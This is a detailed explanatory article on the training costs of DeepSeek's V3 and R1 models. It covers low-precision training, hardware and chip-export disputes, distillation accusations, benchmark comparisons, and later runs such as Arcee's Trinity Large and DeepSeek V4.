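Patel and colleagues write that leading US laboratories "have been doing FP8 training for some time". They name no models and give no evidence, but Inflection's announcement makes the statement plausible. In 2022, Micikevicius and colleagues had already trained language models with up to 175 billion parameters using numbers rounded to FP8, although the arithmetic ran at higher precision. The results were close to those of ordinary 16-bit training.

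In 2025 Zhao and colleagues claimed more narrowly that no open large model had used FP8 in training before V3. Neither Inflection's closed model nor private work in US laboratories contradicts this. DeepSeek's more useful contribution was publishing the method in detail, with code for the multiplications, so that others could test and reuse it.

### Later 8-bit and 4-bit training

Nvidia recommends DeepSeek's combination of strips and blocks for the H100's generation of chips, and its engineers list MiniMax-M2 and Ant Group's Ling-2.0 among the large models that have since used it.

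The strongest evidence that scaling numbers in small groups works over a long training run comes from Mishra and colleagues at Nvidia. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as were used for V3, with E4M3 throughout and one scale for every 32 numbers. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.5 per cent of the BF16 run. This is about the gap DeepSeek allowed for, since a 0.25 per cent difference in a loss of 2 changes perplexity by 0.5 per cent. They simulated the format on older chips, so the test confirms its accuracy but not its speed.

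FP8 training can also work without small scaling groups. *TWEO* (2025) reports that standard training with one scale per tensor collapsed at every size tested, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, but succeeded once the researchers changed it to prevent extreme outliers. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) points to SwiGLU, a function that V3's experts also use, as a common source of outliers. Removing outliers at the source would avoid the extra work of handling many scales. Nvidia trained its Nemotron-H models in FP8 with one scale per tensor by leaving a few layers at higher precision.

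Newer hardware has made part of DeepSeek's work unnecessary. The Tensor Cores in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H800's, apply a scale to each group of 16 or 32 numbers and output the final sum in FP32. They can also compute in 4 bits, at two to three times the speed of FP8. The 4-bit format has only 15 different values, from −6 to 6, so rounding is a much greater problem.

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in this 4-bit format and compared it with an FP8 version based partly on DeepSeek's method. The 4-bit model's error was less than 1 per cent above the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 per cent above it near the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, against 62.62 for the FP8 model, but averaged 56.7 on programming, against 59.5.

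Small groups were not enough at 4 bits. Nvidia also kept about 16 per cent of the multiplication layers in BF16, mixed numbers together to spread out outliers, and rounded gradients up or down at random so the errors would average out. Training diverged when all the multiplication layers used 4 bits. Nvidia has since used the 4-bit format for models it released, including one with 120 billion parameters that, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), was trained on 25 trillion tokens of text.

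## What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million by multiplying the GPU-hours of the final run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives this figure and immediately states that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, developers train a model with and without a feature to measure its effect. The figure also excludes salaries, data costs and hardware purchases.

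### The market reaction in January 2025

V3 and the $5.6 million figure had been public for a month before they alarmed investors. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and over the following weekend its app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Shares in Broadcom, another chip maker, also fell 17 per cent.

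The same article reported that V3 had taken "only two months and less than $6 million to build", without mentioning the exclusion. In the Fortune article *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, McKenna (2025) gave the figure as the cost of R1, for which DeepSeek had published no cost. But McKenna also quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who had noticed DeepSeek's sentence about prior research. Baker thought a laboratory could produce such a model with a $6 million run only if it had much larger clusters and had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research.

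Nobody can say how much of the fall came from misreading the number, since R1's performance and the app's popularity were also news. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor described the worry as "fears of peak spending on GPUs", which they thought mistaken. That worry makes most sense if $6 million is the total budget. If the figure covers only the last step of a much larger programme, a laboratory still needs many GPUs for the rest.

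### Experiments

The largest missing cost that belongs to V3 itself is probably its experiments. DeepSeek described some of them, which allows a rough minimum. It tested its balancing method, multi-token prediction and 8-bit training by training pairs of models at two sizes. If it trained every model separately, the rule of thumb gives:

- six small models, 2.4 billion active parameters, 1.33 trillion tokens each: 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP
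- two large models for the balancing test, 20.9 billion active parameters, 578 billion tokens each: 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- two large models for multi-token prediction, 540 billion tokens each: 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- two large models for 8-bit training, about 0.9 trillion tokens each: 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP

The total is 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 19 per cent of V3's pre-training compute by the same rule. At V3's training speed, this would take about 500,000 GPU-hours and cost $1 million at DeepSeek's assumed price.

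These are only the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models at the research institute Ai2, guessed that V3's pre-training experiments used two to four times the reported amount of computation. That would be 5.6 to 11.2 million GPU-hours, or $11 to $22 million, and at least ten times what the published tests needed.

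Lambert based this on common practice, not on anything from DeepSeek. Laboratories usually test ideas in thousands of runs on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, so that they rarely train a large model that fails. For Tülu 3, a post-training project at Ai2, his own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was satisfied, and only one of them would appear in a table of training costs.

His range is at least physically plausible. On V3's cluster of 2,048 GPUs, the experiments would have taken between 113 and 227 days. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and must have started V3's final run by about the end of October, less than six months later. The lower guess fits in that time, but the higher one would have required an earlier start or more GPUs. DeepSeek did have at least its A100s as well.

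How much research cost to assign to V3 depends partly on accounting choices. Patel and colleagues write that multi-head latent attention took a team several months to develop. DeepSeek first used it in V2, then in V3 and R1. An accountant could assign the whole cost to V2, divide it among the models, or count it once for the company. Another developer who starts from DeepSeek's published papers would avoid much of this cost.

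### Teachers, data and staff

The 5,000 GPU-hours reported for post-training are very unlikely to include training the R1-series model that taught V3, since R1 later turned out to have taken 147,000. DeepSeek has not published the teacher's training cost. If it was about the same as R1's, it would add $0.3 million to the $5.6 million.

Data is the hardest item to price. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), V3's pre-training text came from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek's staff collected and filtered it, removing about six million texts in mathematics alone because they overlapped with test questions. Patel and colleagues list gathering and cleaning data among the missing costs but do not estimate the amount.

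Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and thought employing them could easily cost more than $10 million a year. This figure is cautious, since it comes to only $72,000 per person. Patel and colleagues estimate that the whole company has about 150 employees and report that it allegedly offers promising candidates more than $1.3 million. Even at $10 million a year, salaries for the seven and a half months between V2 and V3 would total about $6 million, slightly more than the cost of the final run.

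| Layer | GPU-hours | Cost, with GPU-hours at $2 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | Hours reported by DeepSeek, price assumed |
| Pre-training experiments | 5.6 to 11.2 million | $11 to $22 million | Lambert's guess |
| R1-type teacher | 0.15 million | $0.3 million | Assumes the same cost as R1 |
| Staff, May to December 2024 | – | $6 million or more | Calculated from Lambert's $10 million a year |
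| Data, and any failed large runs | unknown | unknown | – |
| Total without the unknown items | 8.5 to 14.1 million | $23 to $34 million | Calculated |

On these assumptions, V3 cost four to six times the $5.6 million figure. Most of the increase comes from Lambert's guess about experiments, so the total is no more reliable than that guess. The staff also spent some of their time on other projects.

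### Other prices, and buying instead of renting

DeepSeek's dollar figure rises or falls in proportion to the assumed hourly price.

| Price per GPU-hour | Final run | Final run plus experiments, using Lambert's guess |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2.8 million | $8 to $14 million |
| $2 | $5.6 million | $17 to $28 million |
| $3 | $8.4 million | $25 to $42 million |
| $4 | $11.2 million | $33 to $56 million |

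DeepSeek probably paid no rent for the final run. It calls the cluster its own in the technical report, and Patel and colleagues say it runs most of its own data centres. An owner has to buy the hardware before training anything. RCR Wireless' *Dubious DeepSeek debut dings AI infrastructure drive* assumed $12,500 per GPU, which gives $25.6 million for 2,048 GPUs. Lambert used a market price of $30,000 for an H100. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network of this size costs $9 million.

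The table adds the cost of the network to each GPU price and divides the sum by 71.8 million GPU-hours, which is four years of constant use. All the results are calculated.

| Price per GPU | GPUs and network | Hardware cost per GPU-hour | Share for the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,500 | $35 million | $0.48 | $1.3 million |
| $30,000 | $70 million | $0.98 | $2.7 million |

These sums leave out the rest of the servers, the building, electricity and maintenance. They also assume that every GPU is busy for four years, which no owner achieves. If the GPUs are busy only half the time, the cost per hour of use doubles. Taking all this into account, $2 an hour looks like a reasonable price for an H800.

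A developer repeating V3's final run on its own hardware would need perhaps $35 to $70 million up front, but the run would use up only about 4 per cent of the hardware's four-year life. Adding the purchase price to the $5.6 million would count some of the hardware's cost twice, because the $5.6 million is based on rental prices, which already cover a share of it. Patel and colleagues partly overlook this when they list the total cost of owning the hardware among the things DeepSeek left out. Of the hardware's cost, the $5.6 million leaves out only the share for the hours when the GPUs were doing something else.

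### SemiAnalysis's estimate for the whole company

In the best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total hardware, Patel and colleagues say they believe the company has access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, the H800 and the H20. The H20 is a later model for China with much less computing power. They estimate that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and operating the clusters costs $944 million, which presumably covers several years. Lambert writes that items such as electricity cost more than $10 million a year for clusters of 10,000 or more GPUs.

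heise's *DeepSeek* gives the full breakdown, including High-Flyer's older A100s:

| GPU | Estimated number | Status for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Bought before the restrictions |
| H800 | 10,000 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Restricted; from the grey market, according to heise |
| H20 | 30,000 | Still allowed in January 2025 |

heise reads the $1.6 billion as covering all 60,000 GPUs, which works out at about $27,000 each including servers. Staff salaries come on top.

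The estimate is based on SemiAnalysis's Accelerator Model, which the firm sells, so outsiders cannot easily check it. SemiAnalysis writes "we believe" for the number of GPUs and is more confident of a lower figure, at least $500 million spent on GPUs over DeepSeek's history. Lambert mentions another estimate, equivalent to about 20,000 of the slower A100 GPUs.

Many later statements repeat SemiAnalysis's count. In April 2025, the US House committee that investigates competition with China reported that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors, but Claims Journal (2025) notes that the number came from SemiAnalysis. Dario Amodei, head of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, estimated in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that 50,000 Hopper chips would cost about $1 billion, but he also took the chip count from SemiAnalysis and warned that it might not be true. These figures therefore add little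 support to the original estimate.

Even if the count is right, V3 accounts for only part of the expense. Patel and colleagues say that High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the GPUs, which are in several locations, and use them for trading, research, training and serving users. More than half of the Hopper GPUs are H20s, which Amodei says are less efficient for training than for running finished models.

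The 20,000 H800s and H100s alone would provide about 175 million GPU-hours a year. V3's final run and Lambert's highest guess for its experiments total 14 million, 8 per cent of that. Either most of the fleet's time went on other work, or V3 needed far more experiments than Lambert thought, or the fleet is smaller than SemiAnalysis believes.

This estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's, which found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported its training costs, because the two organizations asked different questions. Epoch AI asked whether the reported GPU-hours were enough to train a model like V3, and stated that its figures excluded experiments, staff and administration. SemiAnalysis asked how much hardware DeepSeek and High-Flyer had bought over the years. A company can own $1.6 billion of servers and still train a model in 2.8 million GPU-hours, which the 20,000 H800s and H100s could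 supply in six days.

Amodei takes DeepSeek's $6 million at face value as the cost of one run, though he adds that outsiders can't verify the number of training tokens. He thinks DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not vastly different from that of US laboratories. Lambert estimates that a year of DeepSeek's operations costs about $500 million, or about 90 times the cost of the final run, but he gives a wide margin because he knows little about business costs in China.

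### What R1 cost

In January 2025 DeepSeek did not disclose how much computation it had used to turn V3 into R1. Patel and colleagues suspected that it withheld the figure because it "would show that they have more GPUs than their narrative suggests", arguing that reinforcement learning on this scale takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training cost about $1 million.

DeepSeek published its own figure for R1's cost in September 2025, when *Nature* printed a revised version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The cost is in the supplement, and an updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes the same details. The company first trained R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and used some of its output to train R1. Both runs used 512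 H800s (64 × 8).

| Step | GPUs × hours | GPU-hours (reported) | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | – | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × about 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | – | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Some reports give 648 GPUs, a misprint of 64 × 8, which is 512. With 648 GPUs, R1-Zero's 198 hours would come to 128,000 GPU-hours, not the reported 101,000. A Reuters report in CTV News gives the right number of GPUs but mentions only the 80 hours for R1. Those hours cost $82,000, just over a quarter of the $294,000.

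The disclosed cost is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch had named batch size as its main uncertainty and assumed 65,536 answers per training step (1,024 questions with 64 answers each). In a similar experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek used 512 (32 questions with 16 answers each). If R1-Zero's training used batches anywhere near that small, it took far less computation than Epoch assumed, and 101,000 GPU-hours would have been plenty even though models generate text slowly. The disclosure also weakens Patel and colleagues' suspicion, since V3's cluster could easily have supplied 512 GPUs for less than 12 days. The figure is still DeepSeek's own, however, and *Nature*'s referees examined the paper but did not audit the company's computers.

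Like V3's $5.6 million, R1's $294,000 covers only the final training. It leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments with a model of about 30 billion parameters on A100s, for which DeepSeek gives no GPU-hours. It also leaves out the work of people who rewrote some model-generated reasoning in a more natural style and checked the results. The largest omission is V3 itself, because R1 starts from V3's base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, first published in *Nature*, opens by saying that DeepSeek made R1 for $300,000, and explains only later that this was on top of about $6 million for V3.

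V3's pre-training and context extension used 2.783 million GPU-hours. Adding R1's 147,000 brings the total to 2.93 million, or $5.86 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The newspapers that priced R1 at "under $6 million" in January had confused it with V3, but their figure is about right for the final runs of both models combined.

### Which chips DeepSeek had

The most serious disagreement about DeepSeek's hardware concerns H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. He may have confused H100s with Hopper GPUs in general. Amodei made that mistake in interviews and later corrected it.

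More specific accusations followed. In February, Reuters reported that Singapore had arrested three people who had allegedly sold advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek (cited by FDD, a Washington think tank, 2025). In April, the House committee cited the arrests when it opened an inquiry into Nvidia and asked the company to name its large customers in 11 Asian countries. In June, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban and had used shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls (NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*). Officials spoke of "large volumes" of H100s.

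Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* adds that, according to Nvidia, the H800s had arrived before the restrictions took effect. Nvidia knows what it sold, but it knows less about what resellers did with its chips, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. The official's claim is also hard to assess from outside. "Access" could mean smuggling, but Chinese companies can also use restricted chips through cloud services in other countries, as a later report by the House Select Committee on China points out.

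DeepSeek's engineers described their A100 cluster in the 2024 Fire-Flyer paper, although Reuters treated a later mention of A100s in the *Nature* supplement as DeepSeek's first admission that it owned them. High-Flyer bought those chips before the export rules existed, so owning them does not support the accusation about H100s.

None of these claims would change the GPU-hour figure much. If DeepSeek secretly owned 10,000 H100s and used them for experiments, the final run would still have taken 2.788 million GPU-hours. If it used H100s for the final run, the figure would also stay about the same, because the two chips compute at the same speed and most of V3's traffic between servers went over InfiniBand. But the claim that DeepSeek trained V3 on chips with slower links would then be false. This is unlikely, because DeepSeek described in detail how it worked around the H800's limits.

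If the accusations of a larger hidden GPU fleet are true, they matter for the cost of experiments and the total computation behind V3. A larger fleet would also have made it easier to fit in an undisclosed failed run, but the accusations are not evidence that one took place.

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the US Commerce Secretary about documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. According to the letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026), Nvidia's technology staff helped DeepSeek to train more efficiently. A Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, dates the documents to 2024. If the account is right, the $5.6 million also leaves out this expert help. The letter says Nvidia treated DeepSeek as a commercial partner entitled to "standard technical support", so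 other customers may well have received similar help.

Moolenaar quotes an internal Nvidia document that gives the figure of 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. Nvidia's staff most likely copied the claim from DeepSeek's technical report. The wording is identical to a sentence in the report's summary, and the letter's phrase "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" also comes from the report. The quotation is therefore not independent confirmation of the hours from DeepSeek's supplier, although a hostile committee with access to Nvidia's files did repeat the figure without disputing it.

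### Whether DeepSeek trained on rivals' outputs

A developer can save effort by training its model on answers from a better one, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models. In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models to build R1. Baker thought R1 would probably have been impossible without access to GPT-4o or o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

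The House committee took up the accusation in April. In its press release (House Select Committee on China (2025)), the committee said DeepSeek had trained on "material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". Its report relies on testimony from OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek. In that testimony, which Calcalist quotes, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards in its models to extract their reasoning. An ordinary customer could not have copied the reasoning steps, because o1 normally showed users only its final answers.

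DeepSeek replied in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had not deliberately added any synthetic data (text written by AI models) to V3's pre-training. It conceded that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Lambert had already pointed out that ChatGPT's output is now so common on the web that developers can hardly filter it out, which makes deliberate copying harder to prove. DeepSeek's researchers also told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

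The AI researcher Huan Sun of Ohio State University called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be entirely sure, but he said other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. This is better evidence than DeepSeek's denial because it does not depend on trusting the company, though DeepSeek could still have used the examples without needing them.

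The committee has since repeated the charge. In a January 2026 letter, Moolenaar accused DeepSeek of stealing intellectual property from US AI companies, and a later committee report refers to capabilities stolen from American laboratories. Both documents cite the April 2025 investigation for DeepSeek's role and add no new evidence of it.

The accusation, if true, does not change the reported GPU-hours, because training on a token takes the same arithmetic whether a person or a model wrote it. Buying the outputs would not have added much to the bill either. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 600,000 reasoning examples of roughly 8,000 tokens each. Generating that many tokens with o1 would have cost about $290,000 at its list price of $60 per million.

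If V3 was distilled from OpenAI's models, part of its ability came from computation that OpenAI paid for, and a developer without a stronger model to copy from might need more than 2.8 million GPU-hours to reach the same level. The effect is probably limited, because web text made up nearly all of V3's training data and its post-training was short. V3 already scored well before post-training, although answers from OpenAI's models in the web text may have helped.

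## How V3 compares with other training runs, before and since

The reported 2.8 million GPU-hours are interesting only if V3 was close to the best models of its day. Most of the evidence for this comes from DeepSeek, which compared V3 with competing models on 22 benchmarks in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The table shows ten of those benchmarks. All scores are percentages, and every model had a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer.

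| Benchmark | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 73.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
| SimpleQA (facts, in English) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 17.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts, in Chinese) | 64.8 | 59.3 | 51.3 | 50.4 |
| FRAMES (questions about long texts) | 73.3 | 80.5 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
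| LiveCodeBench (programming problems, with written reasoning) | 40.5 | 33.4 | 36.3 | 28.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 24.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6 | 16.0 | 45.3 | 5.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 23.3 |

V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on 21 of the 22 benchmarks, GPT-4o on 20 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 16. Its largest leads were in mathematics and competitive programming. It trailed Claude in software engineering and science, and GPT-4o on English facts and long texts. DeepSeek attributes the weakness in English facts to having devoted more training tokens to Chinese knowledge.

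Distillation from an R1-series model probably explains much of V3's lead in mathematics. When DeepSeek tested this method on V2.5, an earlier model, its score rose from 74.6 to 83.2 on MATH-500 and from 31.1 to 37.4 on LiveCodeBench, while its average answer on MATH-500 doubled in length. If V3 gained as much, distillation accounts for more than half of its 15.6-point lead over GPT-4o on MATH-500.

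DeepSeek used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was seven months old when V3 came out. It included newer versions in a separate test of how well models judge answers. On that test at least, the choice of version made little difference. The May, August and November versions scored 84.7, 86.7 and 84.6, and V3 scored 87.0.

### How far behind the frontier V3 was

Two outside assessments put V3 further behind than DeepSeek's table suggests. In one, Epoch AI compared V3's base model with those of the leading US laboratories and estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind them. It did not publish a calculation for the estimate.

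Amodei described V3 as close in performance to US models that were 7 to 10 months older. He was counting from training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote in January 2025, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. He also thought Sonnet was still notably better, especially at real-world coding, which would make 7 to 10 months a minimum estimate of the lag. As head of Anthropic, Amodei has an interest in this comparison, but DeepSeek's own SWE-bench Verified result supports him on coding.

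Both estimates compare V3 with ordinary language models. By December 2024 there were also reasoning models. OpenAI had released the first, o1-preview, in September. DeepSeek's table leaves them out. The company reported that V3 beat o1-preview on MATH-500, but otherwise claimed the best mathematics results only among models without long reasoning. V3 was therefore near the frontier for ordinary models, but further from it on problems where long reasoning helps.

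R1 closed most of that second gap a month later. DeepSeek quoted scores for both R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 was ahead on six. Epoch AI expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because laboratories tend to publish results that favour their own models. R1's additional training took 147,000 GPU-hours, which adds little to the total training time.

### Why Llama 3.1 405B took eleven times as many GPU-hours

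Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times V3's total, and V3 did better on nearly every test. Most of the difference in GPU-hours comes from V3 needing less arithmetic per token, though the comparison did much to make V3's training look like a feat of engineering. The table compares Meta's figure with V3's pre-training, using FLOP counts from Zhao and colleagues.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | V3 | Ratio |
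|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token, billion | 2,448 | 250 | 9.8 |
| Training tokens, trillion | 15.6 | 14.8 | 1.05 |
| Trillion FLOP per second per GPU (calculated) | 344 | 385 | 0.89 |
| GPU-hours, million | 30.84 | 2.664 | 11.6 |

The GPU-hour ratio is the product of the first two ratios divided by the third. Llama used nearly ten times as much arithmetic per token as V3 and slightly more tokens, which together give a ratio of 10.3.

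The rest comes from speed, as DeepSeek's GPUs did about 12 per cent more arithmetic per hour than Meta's. FP8 could explain all of this, because Meta trained in BF16 and Nvidia's engineers put the gain from FP8 at 10 to 25 per cent. If Meta's figure includes work after pre-training, its GPUs were somewhat faster than 344 trillion FLOP per second, and the difference in speed was less than 12 per cent.

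If DeepSeek's GPUs had run at the speed of Meta's, V3's pre-training would have taken 3.0 million GPU-hours instead of 2.7 million. If V3 had needed as much arithmetic per token as Llama, it would have taken 26 million GPU-hours at DeepSeek's actual speed, or about a year and a half on the same cluster. DeepSeek's work on communication and number formats therefore gave it normal throughput per GPU, not several times more, despite chips with slower links and a type of model that is hard to train efficiently.

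Llama 3.1 405B is also an unusually compute-intensive model to compare V3 with. Qwen2.5 72B, a much smaller dense model, was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP using Zhao and colleagues' count of FLOP per token. That is 1.9 times the compute of V3's pre-training, close to Epoch AI's ratio of two for Llama 3 70B. V3 beat Qwen on 21 of the 22 benchmarks. Compared with these smaller dense models, DeepSeek got a clearly better model with about half the compute.

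### Whether V3 was cheaper than the trend

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so V3 could be expected to have some cost advantage over older models. Amodei argues that its entire advantage was to be expected. He guesses that costs fall about fourfold a year, which would make a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o three to four times cheaper to train by the end of 2024. He also assumes that V3 was enough worse than those models to halve the cost again. On these figures, a model like V3 should cost about an eighth as much to train as the US models of a year earlier.

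Amodei puts the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's" and gives no exact number. His trend predicts that V3 would cost one-eighth as much as Sonnet, so V3, at $5.6 million, was ahead of the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million. He concludes that V3 was on trend at best.

The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold guess. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms gave a gain of 1.68 times a year. At that rate, and with the same halving for quality, V3 should have cost about 30 per cent as much as Sonnet, and it would be ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than $19 million. Amodei thinks progress has sped up since 2020, and notes that the old figure leaves out better hardware and more efficient use of it. But his figure for Sonnet's cost, "a few $10M's", could lie on either side of both thresholds, so his numbers are too imprecise to show whether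 V3 was unusually cheap. They do rule out the popular claim that DeepSeek spent millions on what had cost US companies billions.

### A second model from 2,048 GPUs

Arcee AI, a US start-up, has since trained Trinity Large on 2,048 GPUs, as many as DeepSeek used for V3. They were Nvidia B300s, which are two years newer than the H800 and much faster. The model has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). The Decoder reports, citing the company, that training the base model took 33 days.

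Trinity's pre-training took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb, 40 per cent of V3's. It used 1.62 million GPU-hours over 33 days, so each B300 averaged about 227 trillion useful FLOP per second, compared with 342 trillion for each of V3's H800s by the same rule. At the H800s' rate, V3's cluster would have completed Trinity's pre-training computation in 22 days.

Arcee's lower speed has several likely causes. The team trained in BF16 after giving up on an 8-bit format. It was also one of the first to use B300s at this scale, and had recurring GPU faults and software that ran slowly on the new chips. Switching to a newer version late in the run increased speed by about 5 per cent. However, unlike DeepSeek, Arcee spread each layer's experts over only the eight GPUs of a server, so tokens did not have to cross the slower network between servers to reach them.

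Arcee's Trinity takes much of its design from DeepSeek. It uses small routed experts with a shared one, balances the load among them by correcting the routing scores, and adds a weak penalty for imbalance within a text. Arcee therefore avoided some of the research that DeepSeek had to pay for.

Even so, the first few attempts failed. Training went well at first, but then the router sent more and more tokens to a few experts until others collapsed and the model stopped improving. A lower learning rate and other small changes only delayed this. Short of time, Sirovatka and colleagues then made six changes at once, including switching to BF16, doubling the number of ordinary layers at the start of the model from three to six, and replacing DeepSeek's fixed correction steps with ones that shrink as the loads even out. The next run worked, but because the changes were made together, nobody can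 tell whether the 8-bit format had contributed to the failures.

The Trinity team states in its report's summary that all three models in the family completed training with "zero loss spikes". This is true of the run that produced Trinity Large, but the summary omits the failed attempts that the team describes later in the report. DeepSeek's similar statement about V3's stability could also omit failed attempts, though it is not evidence that there were any.

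The Decoder puts the cost of Arcee's project at roughly $20 million, about half of all the venture capital the company had raised. That would be more than $12 for each of the 1.62 million GPU-hours, so the total probably also covers other expenses, such as failed attempts, smaller models or staff. It is still useful to compare with V3's $5.6 million, because it is closer to what a small company would need to raise for such a project.

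The first chat version of Trinity Large performed about as well as V3. It scored 75.3 on MMLU-Pro against V3's 75.9, 23.9 on SimpleQA against 24.9, and 63.3 on GPQA-Diamond against 59.1. But Arcee AI released it more than a year after V3, when these scores were no longer near the frontier. Arcee's *Trinity-Large Preview* compares it with Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, which was ahead on two of the four benchmarks listed, including MMLU-Pro, where it scored 80.5.

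Trinity therefore repeats only part of the V3 case. A small company matched V3's ability with a cluster of the same size and less than half the computation, but did not come close to the best models of its own time. Sirovatka and colleagues call the version they tested preliminary because it had only brief post-training. Arcee later released Trinity-Large-Thinking, a reasoning model built to compete with Anthropic's Claude Opus on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools.

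### V4's size and training

DeepSeek's next generation, V4, has two models, the large V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. The table's rows for FLOP and for time on V3's cluster are calculated from the rule of thumb and V3's speed. A dash means the V4 paper's sections on infrastructure and pre-training do not give the figure.

| | V3 | Trinity Large | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2024 | Early 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 |
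| Chips | 2,048 H800s | 2,048 B300s | – | – |
| Days of pre-training | 54 | 33 | – | – |
| Total parameters, billion | 671 | 400 | 284 | 1,600 |
| Active parameters, billion | 37 | 13 | 13 | 49 |
| Tokens, trillion | 14.8 | 17 | 32 | 33 |
| FLOP in pre-training | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Days on V3's cluster | 54 | 22 | 41 | 160 |
| Standing at release | Close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About level with V3 | Level with GPT-5.2 in reasoning, according to DeepSeek | 3 to 8 months behind the frontier |

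V4-Pro's pre-training took about three times as much computation as V3's. At V3's speed, it would have taken 7.9 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek would have needed about 6,000 H800s to finish in 54 days.

These are rough estimates. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the wider connections between V4's layers lengthen the main part of each training step by 6.7 per cent, which would turn 160 days into about 170. The rule of thumb also doesn't account for V4's training on longer texts than V3, or its use of a form of attention that needs less compute.

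V4's training was less smooth than V3's, too. The prediction error jumped repeatedly, and returning to an earlier copy of the model did not keep the jumps from recurring. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the experts, which routing seemed to make worse. It used two remedies. The first was to choose each batch's experts with the router's parameters from some steps earlier. Training takes about 20 per cent longer with this method, so the software switches it on only for a while after a jump. The second was to cap certain values inside the experts at 10. DeepSeek says both methods work but that it does not fully understand why.

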